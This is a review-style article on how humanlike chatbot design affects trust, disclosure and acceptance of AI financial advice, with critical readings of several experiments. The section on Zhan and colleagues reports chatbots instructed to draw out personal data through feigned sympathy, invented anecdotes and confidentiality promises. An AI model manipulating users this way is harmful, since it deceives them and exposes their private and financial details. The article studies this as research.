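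Schimmelpfennig and colleagues emphasize differences between countries. In Brazil, humanlike design made people more willing to use the chatbot again and more likely to see it as a friend, and they reported more trust in it. In Japan, the version with the human name, emojis and informal tone but without the added warmth had the opposite effects. The researchers suggest that Japanese users, who are familiar with humanlike machines, may notice inauthenticity more quickly.

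The evidence that these effects depend on culture is thin. Each version was tested on only about 100 people per country. The country comparisons cover six outcomes, six countries and three humanlike versions, which makes 108 estimates, and about five of those would be significant by chance if the design had no effect. The researchers call the comparisons exploratory, but they state their conclusion about culture more confidently. They also write in their abstract that humanlike design reliably made the chatbot seem more human in all the countries sampled, but in their country results, the effect of the fully humanlike version was significant in Brazil, Germany and the United States and not in Egypt, India or Japan.

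The Japanese result could be consistent with Gupta and Chauhan's finding that human-likeness and trust are more strongly associated in Eastern cultures. Japanese users may well trust a chatbot more when it seems human to them, even if emojis and slang don't have that effect.

### Seeming competent and seeming to have feelings

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust stayed flat because human-likeness raises trust only when people also see the software as capable and on their side. Participants rated the humanlike chatbot higher than the plain one on qualities such as warmth and empathy, but not on competence, intelligence or how far it shared their goals. The experiment could not test this explanation because the researchers did not vary how capable the chatbot was.

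Better evidence comes from research on which mental abilities people attribute to software. Psychologists often distinguish intelligence, which includes memory, reasoning and planning, from experience, the capacity to feel things such as fear or pleasure. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults to rate how far ChatGPT had each kind of ability, on a scale from 1 to 100. The average was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. The median rating for consciousness was 6, which suggests that the 75% who called GPT-4o conscious in the ten-country study were using the word loosely.

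The same people also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw advice presented as ChatGPT's and could change their minds. The researchers had actually taken the advice from earlier participants' answers so that they could control its accuracy. It was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants were on their own.

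People who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent were more likely to switch to its answer, while those who attributed more feeling to it were slightly less likely to. Ratings of its consciousness had a weak negative correlation with switching (−0.10), and the data fitted no correlation about 50 times better than a positive one. Yet people who rated ChatGPT as more conscious also said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), so a researcher who asked only about trust would have drawn the wrong conclusion about who followed the advice.

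The results also allow a rough estimate of discrimination. Each question had two possible answers, so whenever a participant and the advice disagreed, exactly one of them was right. Participants and the advice were about equally accurate overall, so the advice was right in about half of those disagreements. Participants switched in 58% of them, but their accuracy rose by only 0.4 percentage points. These averages imply that they followed about 60% of the good advice and 57% of the bad, a discrimination of roughly 0.03, so they could barely tell when to switch. This did not lower their accuracy, since a switch was about as likely to help as to hurt. With advice worse than their own judgement, the same habit would have made them less accurate.

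Colombatto and colleagues measured the opinions people already held of ChatGPT and didn't change how intelligent or emotional it seemed. People who think highly of its intelligence may differ from others in many ways. For example, frequent users of digital assistants such as Siri took more of the advice, and frequent users of companion apps took less. The task was also purely factual, and the researchers point out that an apparent capacity for emotion might matter more when someone wants advice on a relationship. Financial advice falls somewhere between the two, because it includes factual questions, such as whether a fund's fees are too high, and questions that are only partly factual, such as whether to lend money to a brother.

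Other studies give warmth a larger role. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) analyzed more than 2,000 conversations and found that warmth, competence and the ability to understand what the user is thinking all predicted trust. In the experiment reported in *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?*, people who found the robot warmer expected to trust it more, but finding it more human made no significant difference once warmth was accounted for. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which warmth built more trust than competence when a chatbot was humanlike, while competence built more when it was machinelike.

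These results suggest that warmth has some effect. They are harder to compare with those of Colombatto and colleagues, because trust ratings and changed answers measure different things. The systematic review includes one experiment on accepting advice, in which describing the adviser as more human made a difference only after the researchers adjusted for how competent it seemed. This is consistent with the idea that any explanation must include competence, but it doesn't show that warmth needs competence to work.

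Another explanation for the lack of effect in the trust game is that human cues might add one kind of trust while reducing another. Xu and colleagues note that people sometimes trust a machinelike system more because they expect machines to be objective. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025), in a meta-analysis of how customers respond to automated and human agents, describe automated agents as hybrids that make customers feel they are dealing with a machine and also with someone. If a friendlier manner strengthens the second feeling and weakens the first, the effects on trust could cancel out. Colombatto and colleagues' finding about experience gives this explanation some support, since they suspect that people see emotional software as volatile or biased. But in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiment, the humanlike chatbot scored no lower for competence than the plain one, and a lower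 score would be likely if it had lost much of a machine's apparent reliability.

The evidence is mixed on whether a bank could change what people believe about a chatbot's mind by presenting it differently. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, varied whether a news story described the technology in human or computational terms, and found no effect on what 529 people thought ChatGPT could think or feel. But Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, found that calling the systems companions changed people's views. If Colombatto and colleagues are right, selling an adviser as a companion would increase reliance if it makes the software seem to understand more, but could reduce reliance if it makes the software seem more emotional.

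### Voices

Xu and colleagues found that voice had only a small effect on trust (0.13), but that figure comes mostly from comparisons of different robot voices, such as a human recording and a synthetic one. It doesn't show whether people trust spoken advice more than the same advice in writing.

Michelle Cohn and colleagues tested this in *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024). They had 2,165 Americans use what looked like a language model, which answered either in text alone or in text and speech, and either used the word "I" or avoided it. People who both read and heard the answers found the system more human and rated its information as more accurate. *Humanizing Machines* (2025), a framework for designing humanlike language models, cites the experiment as evidence that "I" makes a system seem more credible and less risky, but that effect appeared in only one of the contexts tested.

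Adding speech to an answer can't make it more accurate, so the higher ratings show that people treated the voice as evidence of accuracy. That is closer to overtrust than a general increase in trust is. But the participants only rated the answers, and Colombatto and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that they would have acted on them. The text also stayed on the screen, whereas someone who only hears an answer has nothing to look back at. To find the mistake in OpenAI's sample savings plan by ear, a user would have to remember five spending caps and compare each with what she usually spends.

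Trust may depend on a voice's tone as well as its presence. *Talking body*, an experiment on the bodies and voices of software agents, describes earlier research in which a "smiling voice" increased people's trust and kept it higher even when they had evidence that the agent was untrustworthy. Few other findings suggest that a human cue can sustain trust despite contrary evidence.

A more human voice can also put people off. The uncanny valley is the unease some people feel at something almost human. Text chatbots rarely provoke it, but *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), a study of AI personality, warns that it can return when a voice sounds more realistic than the rest of the conversation. A caller who hears a warm voice with audible breaths will expect the system to handle an interruption, and may be disturbed when it keeps talking.

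The evidence that a mismatch between an agent's voice and its appearance reduces trust is mixed. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a systematic review, includes a study in which participants discussed depression with an agent for 15 minutes. Trust fell among those who felt uncomfortable about the mismatch between its voice and its body, but not among the others. In an experiment covered by *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a mismatch between voice and appearance made no difference to trusting behaviour. Averages may hide a minority who find the agent creepy and trust it less, while other people may not be much bothered by a synthetic voice coming from a realistic face.

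### Faces

Adding a face does little by itself to raise trust. In Xu and colleagues' meta-analysis, a humanlike appearance had the smallest effect on trust of the main cues, at 0.10 to 0.12. Facial expressions and gaze seem to matter more, with an effect of 0.17 to 0.28. However, that range comes from just six results and 473 people, and its lower figure isn't statistically distinguishable from the effect of appearance.

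Animation doesn't guarantee a stronger effect either. In a student thesis, van Driel showed people recordings of the same customer support conversation with no avatar, a still one, or one whose facial expressions changed. The three groups found the chatbot equally human. Individual participants who found it more human also trusted it more, as in much of this research. The recordings were a weak test of a face, however, because the avatar never looked at or responded to the viewer.

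Eye contact may change behaviour without changing trust. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot that appeared to look at people made them feel more moral pressure and was better at getting them to donate money. Someone who gives because they feel watched may not believe the robot is competent or kind. An AI investment adviser with a steady gaze might similarly make it awkward to say no. A questionnaire about trust wouldn't measure this pressure, so a firm could truthfully report that the face had not increased trust.

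The faces in these experiments are unfamiliar to the participants. "David", the adviser in Reani and colleagues' experiment, had only a stranger's photograph. In 2018 the Swiss bank UBS tried an animated double of its economist Daniel Kalt, which talked to clients from a screen. Kalt has a job title, a public record and clients who have heard him speak. A client who trusts the double because she respects Kalt is responding to evidence of competence as well as a pleasant face, but the evidence is about Kalt's competence, not the double's.

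Whether that trust is misplaced depends on how the double's words are produced. If Kalt has written or approved them, his reputation is a fair guide to their quality, much as it would be for a recorded lecture. If software composes answers as it goes, the client can learn very little from his past forecasts about what it will say next. The face and voice would be the same in both cases, so she could not tell which she was dealing with unless the bank told her.

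## What people tell a humanlike adviser, and whether they ask for advice

An adviser can only fit advice to the facts the client gives. Suppose the heir with $40,000 to invest also owes $12,000 on credit cards at 24% interest. If she mentions it, a competent adviser will tell her to pay off the debt first, which saves her about $2,900 a year in interest. If she is ashamed of the debt and leaves it out, the same adviser may put all $40,000 into a cautious fund, which would be good advice for someone without the debt but would leave her still paying that interest.

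Researchers use the term "disclosure" for what users reveal about themselves. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026) reports that finance experts think AI advice works best for very basic questions and for people who provide a lot of data in detailed prompts. Many questions fall between these two cases, where a chatbot that knows too little about the user can be confidently wrong. The missing information isn't always the user's fault, since language-model advisers sometimes fail to draw out what people want.

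The same details could also be used against her. People may tell more to an AI they think of as a friend, as *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* points out, but the information goes to the company that operates it. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) adds that research on disclosure deals almost entirely with the chat itself, although logs and stored memories outlast it. The company now knows that she pays 24% and is embarrassed about it. If it also sells loans, it could offer to refinance the debt at 19%, which would look like help even though she has enough cash to pay off the debt.

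Many people already tell chatbots a great deal about their money. *Data: Americans Are Using Chatbots for Financial Advice* (El Issa, 2026) reports a Harris Poll survey for the personal finance company NerdWallet that included 496 Americans who had asked a chatbot about their finances. Of these, 38% had shared their credit score, 34% the interest rates on their debts and 27% the balances. An adviser can use all of this information. But 10% had shared account numbers and 9% their Social Security number, which do not improve the advice and could help someone steal from them. The 9% is a rough figure because it represents only about 45 people.

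### Reciprocity and the fear of being judged

Humanlike design could lead people to disclose more or less. People tend to confide in those who confide in them, so they may open up to software that expresses sympathy or talks about itself. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025), a paper on conversational software, cites several studies in which people told a chatbot more after it had "disclosed" something to them. But people also hide things from anyone who might think less of them, so they could be more guarded with software that feels like a person. The same paper notes that studies conflict on how social presence, the sense of dealing with someone, relates to disclosure. It adds that people often hold back because they expect a chatbot to judge them. It also describes Sundar and Kim's finding that people disclose more readily when they believe machines are more secure and trustworthy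 than humans. Those people might say less to software that seemed less like a machine.

Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014), in *It's Only a Computer*, separated the effect of a humanlike manner from the effect of believing that a person is watching. They recruited 239 adults for a health interview with an animated woman on a screen, who asked questions such as how easily they slept, nodded as they spoke and offered sympathy. They told some participants that the interviewer was fully automated, and others that a person in another room was watching them and controlling her. Regardless of what participants were told, a person controlled the animated woman in some interviews and software did in the rest.

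After the interview, participants who believed the interviewer was automated reported less fear that it would judge them than those who believed a person was operating it (average scores of 16.5 and 18.6). Gratch and colleagues put this effect at 0.75 standard deviations, but their test statistic implies about 0.4. The first group also scored lower on a scale that measures how hard people try to make a good impression (56.3 against 59.8, p = 0.05). Whether a person was really in control made no difference to either score.

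Both groups met the same smiling, nodding character, so the fear came from thinking that a person was listening. One participant who had heard about the operator complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." A humanlike adviser can apparently seem sympathetic without making people feel watched, as long as they believe that nobody is operating it. Telling users that the adviser is an AI might therefore make some of them more open.

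The experiment has two weaknesses. The questionnaires measured how people felt about disclosing, not what they disclosed. USC Today's account of the team's journal article goes further, reporting that people were more honest about their symptoms when they believed no human was observing. The researchers also dropped 94 participants, most of them because they gave the wrong answer when asked who had controlled the interviewer. The remaining participants had all accepted what they were told, so the groups may have differed in ways that random assignment would otherwise have evened out.

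The advantage may also fade. Gratch and colleagues cite research in which patients tried harder to look good the longer they dealt with a virtual human, while patients who used a text-based system tried less hard over time. This change over time would matter more than the first conversation for a banking app that someone might keep for ten years.

Reciprocity should have a stronger effect when people have little to be ashamed of, and a field experiment in retail fits that expectation. In *Estimating the Impact of "Humanizing" Customer Service Chatbots*, Schanke and colleagues (2021) worked with an American clothing retailer that buys used clothes from its customers. A chatbot took a description of the clothes, made a cash offer and, if the customer accepted, produced a shipping label. The researchers randomly varied how humanlike the chatbot was. Customers completed more sales with the more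 humanlike versions and were more willing to give them personal information.

These were real customers with money at stake, unlike the participants in most experiments on humanlike design. But customers had to supply some details to get a shipping label, so part of the extra disclosure may come from those who had already decided to sell. The details were also about items such as old coats, which few people mind describing to a chatbot.

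### Chatbots built to collect personal details

The reciprocity argument matters more with language models because they can keep up a sympathetic conversation on almost any subject. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) cites studies in which humanlike cues and empathetic replies led people to disclose more, even if they were otherwise careful about privacy.

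*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) tested how much personal information a chatbot's operator could get users to reveal. In the study, 502 people were randomly assigned to 12 chatbots, each pairing one of three language models with one of four sets of instructions. Participants could talk about anything, and they learned the study's real purpose only at the end.

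The benign chatbots just held a conversation. The direct ones asked for personal information at every turn, and the "user-benefits" ones answered the user's question before asking. The reciprocal ones also answered first, but then sympathised, told short stories about other people in similar situations and promised confidentiality. The researchers used software to count the personal details in each conversation. They confirmed 40 cases of false information by comparing what participants told the chatbot with what they had told Prolific, the recruitment website.

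| Chatbot's instructions | Personal details collected | Conversations in which users expressed discomfort with the questions | Confirmed cases of false information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Fewest | Not reported | 3 |
| Direct | Most | 33.6% | 16 |
| User-benefits | Most | 19% | 17 |
| Reciprocal | In between | None | 4 |

All three kinds of collecting chatbot asked for information about equally often, and the reciprocal ones did not collect the most. But their reciprocal manner kept most people from becoming suspicious. People trusted the reciprocal chatbots as much as the benign ones and found their questions just as relevant and justified, although they gave the reciprocal ones far more information. By contrast, one user of a direct chatbot wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated," and others gave false names or said only that they came from Europe.

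An honest adviser is better off with fewer but more accurate facts, since a false age can ruin a pension plan. A dishonest operator benefits from them in the same way. Zhan and colleagues made an ordinary model collect personal information using only a written instruction, which the user cannot see.

It isn't clear how much of this came from the warmth. The reciprocal chatbots also promised confidentiality, which could ease privacy worries whatever the tone, and their questions followed more naturally from what the user had just said. A few participants found the stories about other people "inauthentic", and one asked why a mere AI needed the information. Most of what people revealed was fairly harmless, such as their age, hobbies and country. They mentioned income and health less often.

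Zhan and colleagues also tried a form that asked people for personal details before the chat, in return for a more personalised conversation. Only 24% gave any, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to the chatbots designed to collect them. The blunt chatbots collected the most, so this gap must come mainly from being asked in conversation. Robo-adviser customers usually have to complete a questionnaire to get a portfolio, so a bank that replaced the form with a chat could not expect nearly as large an increase, though it might still learn things that no form would have asked about.

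### Embarrassing money questions

People are likely to have a strong fear of being judged about debt and overspending. In El Issa's survey, 28% of those who had asked a chatbot about money said they did so partly because they wanted a non-judgmental response, and 12% had been too embarrassed to ask a real person. Speed was a more common reason, at 50%. Fortune (2025) reported a survey in which three in four users said AI lets them ask financial questions they are too embarrassed to ask others. The results probably differ because of the wording, since many more people would agree that a chatbot lets them ask such questions than have used one for that reason.

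*Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* (Vereckey) describes three experiments by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang. In one, 965 people imagined having a problem such as a large credit card debt. For some the cause was beyond their control, such as medical bills, and for others it was frivolous spending. Most wanted to explain the problem to a human adviser, except when the cause was embarrassing. With another 744 people, the researchers varied both the embarrassment and the advisers' described competence. They found that people could prefer an AI adviser either because it seemed highly skilled or because it spared them enough shame.

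In the third experiment, participants wrote to a human or an AI adviser about an embarrassing financial or technical problem of their own, and earned more for revealing more. They justified their behaviour to the human 33% of the time and to the AI 15% of the time. Fewer excuses may make an account clearer, but an excuse can contain something the adviser needs to know, such as that a partner gambles.

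The study by So, Sussman and Yang compared AI with humans, not plain software with humanlike software. If people confess to AI because nobody is there to judge them, they might confess less to a bank's AI adviser that seems more like a person. Gratch and colleagues' results suggest that a humanlike manner needn't have this effect as long as users are sure that no person is listening. In a similar warning to firms, So says that clients who suspect a human will later read the conversation have no reason to be franker with the AI. An adviser modelled on a real employee, like UBS's double of Daniel Kalt, might raise that suspicion more than an invented character would. A direct test would have people describe the same debt to a plain chatbot and a humanlike one.

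### Asking for advice

A request for advice is also a disclosure, because it reveals that the client doesn't know what to do. If that is harder to admit to something humanlike, a friendly adviser could go unused by the people who need it. Back, Morana and Spann (2023), in *When do robo-advisors make us better investors?*, looked for this in two experiments on the disposition effect, which is investors' tendency to sell investments that have gained value and hold on to those that have lost it. The measure is

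disposition effect = share of gains realised − share of losses realised

An investor realises a gain or loss by selling, and each unit she could sell in a given round counts as one opportunity. Suppose she buys 10 units at 100. The price falls to 95 in the next round, then rises to 100.7 and 106.7, and she sells everything at 106.7. She took none of her 10 opportunities to sell at a loss. She took 10 of her 20 opportunities to sell at a gain, which came from holding 10 units in each of the last two rounds. Her disposition effect is therefore 10/20 − 0/10 = 0.5. The measure ranges from −1, for someone who takes every opportunity to sell at a loss and none to sell at a gain, to 1, for someone who does the opposite.

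In the experiments, participants traded six assets for ten rounds and kept part of what they earned. Every asset started at 100 and rose by 6% or fell by 5% each round. Each asset had a fixed chance of rising, between 40% and 60%, but participants didn't know which asset had which chance. The asset with the highest price was therefore the most likely to be the best one, and the sensible strategy was to buy it and sell the rest. Following that strategy gave an average disposition effect of −0.45, so in this game a lower disposition effect means better decisions.

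The robo-adviser recommended that strategy. It was called Charles, had a picture, referred to itself as "I" and answered typed questions, including "How are you?" In Study 1 (195 participants), the disposition effect averaged 0.06 among people without an adviser and −0.07 among those who could consult Charles. People with access to Charles also sold more of their losing assets (23% of opportunities against 14%) and ended with portfolios worth 3.7% more. But 20 of the 96 people with access never asked for advice, even though it was free and correct.

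Study 2 compared Charles with a plain version that had no name or picture and gave the same advice at the click of a button marked "Recommendation". Of its 407 participants, 388 remained after attention checks. Half had to ask for advice, and the other half received it automatically at the start of every round.

| How advice arrived | Adviser | Average requests for advice | Never asked | Disposition effect | Final portfolio |
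|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | Humanlike | 3.14 | 29.5% | −0.05 | 2,118 |
| On request | Plain | 5.51 | 12.5% | −0.11 | 2,097 |
| Automatically | Humanlike | – | – | −0.13 | 2,126 |
| Automatically | Plain | – | – | −0.11 | 2,143 |

People asked the humanlike adviser for advice much less often, and more than twice as many never asked. People with the humanlike adviser also had a disposition effect (the tendency to sell winning investments more readily than losing ones) that was larger by 0.06. This difference disappeared when the adviser gave advice without being asked.

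The fall in requests is well supported, but the effect on trading is less certain, because the test of whether humanlike design mattered more when people had to ask was significant only at the 10% level. Back and colleagues get a firmer result by multiplying the fall in requests, about 2.45, by the reduction in the disposition effect associated with each extra request, 0.018. This gives an indirect increase in the disposition effect of 0.044 (95% confidence interval 0.022 to 0.073). The calculation treats every request as equally useful, which seems doubtful because users of the plain adviser who had to ask saw its advice about half as often as those who got it automatically, yet had the same disposition effect.

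The humanlike adviser also didn't cost people money in the game. Those who had to ask it for advice finished 20 points ahead of users of the plain one, a tiny difference compared with the standard deviation of about 280. Over more rounds, worse decisions would probably show up in the final scores.

### Dependence or typing

Back and colleagues think people asked Charles less because asking someone for help feels like admitting dependence. They cite an experiment in which humanlike helpers made computer games less enjoyable by reducing players' sense of autonomy. In their own study, they reach this explanation by ruling out others. Participants' trust in the two advisers did not differ significantly. The people who never asked had a disposition effect of around 0.1 with either adviser, worse than the average in every group, so being better investors does not explain why they didn't ask.

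Effort is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the plain adviser needed one click and Charles needed a typed message. Back and colleagues reply that one word, such as "Help", was enough, and that people interacted with the two advisers about equally often when small talk and other questions are counted (4.8 messages to Charles and 5.5 clicks). But typing "How are you?" out of curiosity doesn't show that someone would type a request for advice in each of ten rounds. The button also reminded people every round that a recommendation was available, while those with an empty chat box had to think of asking.

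Automatic advice removes both the typing and any feeling of dependence, so either explanation could account for why the difference disappeared. The questionnaire gives some reason to favour effort. Participants rated Charles as only marginally more social than the button (p = 0.046), so consulting it probably did not feel much more like admitting weakness. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving Charles a button too, or by making users of the plain adviser type their requests.

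The same team had found a similar drop in requests in an earlier experiment with the same flaw. Back, Morana and Spann (2021), in *Do Robo-Advisors Make Us Better Investors?*, compared a humanlike adviser that people typed requests to with one they consulted by pressing a button, and found that people used the button more often. Those who did ask the humanlike adviser were more likely to follow its suggestions, perhaps because the people willing to type a request were the ones who most wanted advice. The two tendencies offset each other, so humanlike design alone did not reduce the disposition effect.

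## Whether people follow a humanlike adviser more

Experiments conflict on whether people are more likely to follow a humanlike adviser. People have accepted unsuitable portfolios far more often from a friendly chatbot than from an online form, but in other experiments they were less willing to follow a robo-adviser when it had a name.

### Replacing a form with a conversation

Hildebrand and Bergner (2020), in *Conversational robo advisors as surrogates of trust*, ran four experiments comparing a robo-adviser's usual questionnaire with a conversation. The participants were private investors with an interest in financial services, so few can have been complete novices. Some used a static form to answer questions about their finances, goals and attitude to risk. Others answered the same questions, in the same order, in a chat window.

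In Study 1 (307 participants), the researchers measured only opinions. One of the two chat versions just asked the questions, while the other also displayed emoticons and responded to answers with remarks such as "Great, thanks!" Participants rated their affective trust in the adviser and the benevolence of the firm behind it on 7-point scales. They also wrote their thoughts about the adviser and marked each as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (1).

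| Average rating | Form | Chat without friendly remarks | Chat with friendly remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective trust in the adviser | 3.27 | 3.90 | 4.37 |
| Benevolence of the firm | 3.22 | 3.75 | 4.03 |
| Tone of participants' own thoughts | −0.19 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

More than half of the rise in affective trust came from the conversation itself, before the software said anything friendly. But the trust scale partly measures the chatbot's design. For one item, people rated whether the system "displayed a warm and caring attitude toward me", and a chatbot that thanks people and sends them smiley faces has arguably done so. The ratings of the firm are more informative. People who used the chat thought the firm cared more about their welfare, although the conversation had told them nothing extra about the firm's fees or whose interests the firm served.

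In Study 2, each of the 309 participants received 100,000 virtual coins and a portfolio that matched their answers, with 5%, 30% or 85% in stocks. They decided what share of the coins to invest in the portfolio, and the rest earned nothing. One participant, drawn at random, won a real dollar for every 100 coins of profit.

Users of the friendly chat invested 62.71% of their coins on average, compared with 55.69% for users of the form. The difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation, less than half the size of the chat's effect on affective trust in the same study. Much of it came from people who invested everything, who made up 19.4% of chat users but only 7.8% of form users. Without them, the averages work out to about 54% for the chat and 52% for the form, so the chat seems to have persuaded a minority to invest all their coins and hardly changed what the rest did.

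In this game, the winner received a share of any profit but owed nothing for a loss, so anyone who cared only about the prize should have invested everything with either adviser. Chat users came closer to doing that, so their greater reliance on the adviser is not evidence of overtrust.

### Accepting the wrong portfolio

Study 3 is a better test of overtrust because Hildebrand and Bergner deliberately gave all 154 participants unsuitable advice. Investors whose answers put them in the upper half of the risk scale received a portfolio designed to preserve capital, and everyone else received an aggressive one with a large share of stocks. Of those who used the friendly chat, 73.4% accepted their portfolio, compared with 40.0% of those who filled in the form.

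The gap was similar for cautious investors who were offered too much risk (71.2% against 38.0%) and for bold investors who were offered too little (80.0% against 44.0%). Judging from the percentages, only 45 participants were bold investors, so their figures are rough. Across the whole sample, the true gap is plausibly between about 19 and 48 percentage points, and even 19 points would be a large effect for a change of format.

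Such a mistake could be expensive. Suppose the heir with $40,000 mainly wants to avoid losses. With the proportions from Study 2, a cautious portfolio would put $2,000 of her money in stocks and an aggressive one $34,000. A 30% fall in the stock market would then cost her about $600 with the cautious portfolio and $10,200 with the aggressive one.

Hildebrand and Bergner call the recommendations "objectively wrong", which is fair for people at either end of the risk scale but less clear for those near the middle. Someone just above the midpoint received a very cautious portfolio, when a balanced one would probably have suited them. Accepting it might reduce their growth somewhat but would hardly be reckless.

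A more serious limitation is that nobody in Study 3 received good advice, so the study cannot show whether the chat made people more willing to accept any portfolio or worse at telling suitable portfolios from unsuitable ones. Form users accepted 40% of unsuitable portfolios and chat users 73%. Discrimination is the acceptance rate for suitable portfolios minus the rate for unsuitable ones. If form users would have accepted 50% of suitable portfolios and chat users 85%, discrimination would be about 0.1 with either adviser, and the chat would have raised acceptance of both kinds of portfolio by similar amounts. If the rates were instead 80% and 90%, discrimination would be 0.40 with the form and 0.17 with the chat.

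However, chat users accepted 73.4% of the bad advice, so their discrimination could not have exceeded 0.27 even if they would have accepted every suitable portfolio. If form users would have accepted more than about two-thirds of suitable portfolios, the chat must have lowered discrimination. It seems quite likely that they would have, since suitable portfolios match what people have just said they want, but Hildebrand and Bergner did not test this.

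Testing this would mean repeating Study 3 with suitable portfolios for half of the participants. If each person judged one portfolio, the experiment would need roughly 1,200 people, nearly eight times as many as the original, to reliably detect a fall of 0.15 in discrimination.

### Accepting higher fees

In Study 4, the researchers told all 259 participants that an ideal portfolio has 30% in active funds, whose managers try to beat the market, and 70% in passive funds, which usually track an index. The adviser then recommended a larger share of active funds, which would raise the client's annual fees and be profitable for the firm. Participants could choose any share.

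Before choosing, half of the participants saw a prominent disclaimer. It warned that the advice might rest on partial information and that an automated adviser might be "programmed to act in the interest of the company providing the advisory service".

| Average share chosen for active funds | No disclaimer | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Form | 33.04% | 32.46% |
| Friendly chat | 43.95% | 39.73% |

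People who used the form stayed close to 30%, while chat users went well above it. Without the disclaimer, the chat added about 11 percentage points. For someone with $40,000, that would move about $4,400 into active funds. If those funds cost one percentage point a year more than passive ones, she would pay an extra $44 a year, and a bank with a million such clients would collect an extra $44 million a year.

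These participants had a reason to doubt the advice, because they had just read that 30% was ideal. Study 4 therefore comes closer than Study 3 to showing that people set aside information they already had. But the participants may have assumed that a personal recommendation overrides a general rule, which is often sensible.

Hildebrand and Bergner found no significant effect of the disclaimer and concluded that people are "not sufficiently attuned" to question automated advice. But the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. In the chat group, the share in active funds was 4.2 percentage points lower with the disclaimer, and the reported test statistics are compatible with anything from a 1-point rise to a 9-point fall. A 9-point fall would have cancelled most of the chat's effect.

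### How much of the effect is affective trust?

Hildebrand and Bergner argue that people follow the chat adviser because they feel more affective trust in it, but their estimates suggest that this trust explains less than half of the effect. In Study 3, the chat raised affective trust by 1.54 points, and each extra point was associated with a rise of about 10 percentage points in acceptance. Multiplying the two gives about 15 of the 33 percentage points that the chat added to acceptance. In Study 4, the same calculation (1.79 × 2.42) gives 4.3 of the 9.2 points that the chat added on average.

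Even these shares depend on the assumption that trust caused the decisions. In Study 4, participants rated their trust after choosing their funds, and people who have just taken an adviser's recommendation have a motive to think well of the adviser. The studies also don't report cognitive trust. People may have followed the chat's advice because it seemed more capable than the form, or because they believed it had tailored the portfolio more closely to them.

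Effort is another possible explanation. Across the studies, the chat took 288 seconds on average and the form took 162. People who have spent nearly five minutes describing their finances may be reluctant to disregard the result.

### Making an adviser friendlier

Replacing a form with a friendly chat changes many things at once. Other researchers have made smaller changes and generally found weaker effects on behaviour.

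*The Effect of Anthropomorphism on Investment Decision-Making with Robo-Advisor Chatbots* (Morana, Gnewuch and colleagues, 2020) compared chatbots with different levels of humanlike design in a laboratory experiment with 183 people. The design affected how much social presence people felt. Social presence had no direct effect on how likely people were to follow the chatbot's recommendation, but it had an indirect effect through trust. People who felt more social presence trusted the chatbot more, and people who trusted it more were more likely to follow its recommendation. As in Reani and colleagues' experiment, the researchers did not vary trust itself, so these links may not be causal.

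*Investment Decisions with Robo-Advisors* (Adam, Toutaoui and colleagues, 2019) reports an online experiment with 278 participants on how much people invest. The experiment varied the adviser's verbal and visual human cues and whether its recommendation included a personalised anchor, a figure that pulls a person's own choice towards it. Both features increased social presence, and people who felt more social presence invested more. The human cues raised investment through social presence, while the anchor also raised it directly.

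This suggests that, for a bank, the amount an adviser recommends may matter as much as the adviser's personality. Adam and colleagues see their results as a way to help people who save and invest too little, but the same features could lead someone with high-interest debts to invest money she should use to repay them.

Breuer, Breuer and Renerken, in *In Design and Humans we Trust?*, measured more precisely how far people move towards advice, and paid participants according to how their investments performed. Participants divided €50,000 of play money among savings and several stocks or funds, once for each of four sets of investments. They then answered the adviser's questions, received its recommendations and made the four decisions again. The recommendations were sound because they spread the money widely, for example by favouring a world index fund over single-country funds.

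The weight of advice works only for a single number, so Breuer and colleagues devised a version for whole portfolios:

advice discounting = distance between final choice and advice ÷ distance between first choice and advice

A score of 0 means an investor followed the advice completely, and 1 means she ignored it. Suppose she first keeps €10,000 in savings and puts €40,000 into a German index fund. The adviser recommends keeping the same amount in savings but putting the €40,000 into a world fund instead. If she moves €10,000 from the German fund to the world fund, she has made a quarter of the recommended change, so her score is 0.75.

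In the first experiment, 135 participants used either a colourful adviser with informal language and smiley faces or a black-and-white one with formal language. The friendlier version did not increase trust. People followed its advice slightly more, but this result was significant only at the 10% level, and only after the researchers controlled for participants' personalities and cultural attitudes. This is weak evidence that a friendlier style can help people accept good advice.

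Breuer and colleagues also varied the number of questions and found that people who answered 23 followed the advice less than those who answered one, although the software based its recommendation on the same single answer in both cases. This makes it less likely that Hildebrand and Bergner's results arose because the effort of answering questions made people more attached to the advice.

In a second experiment, 84 other people received the software's advice from a bank employee on a video call. They trusted this adviser more, by about 0.43 points on a 5-point scale, but discounted the advice by about 16 percentage points more. Breuer and colleagues attribute this to betrayal aversion, meaning that people may avoid depending on a person because being let down by one hurts more than being let down by a machine. The human and software groups took part in separate experiments, so other differences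 between them may have contributed. Still, a firm that relied on a trust questionnaire would have expected clients to follow the human more.

In the largest of these experiments, too, participants' trust in an adviser did not match what they did with their money. Kaiser, Schallner and Manewitsch (2023), in *Eye Contact Matters for Consumer Trust*, showed each of 4,500 Americans one of nine advisers. Eight were versions of an actress, a filmed robot, an animated robot with a human face and an animated robot with a plastic face, each shown with and without eye contact. The ninth was a text-based website. Participants then decided how much to invest and whether a person or a machine should manage the money, and their pay depended on how the simulated investment performed.

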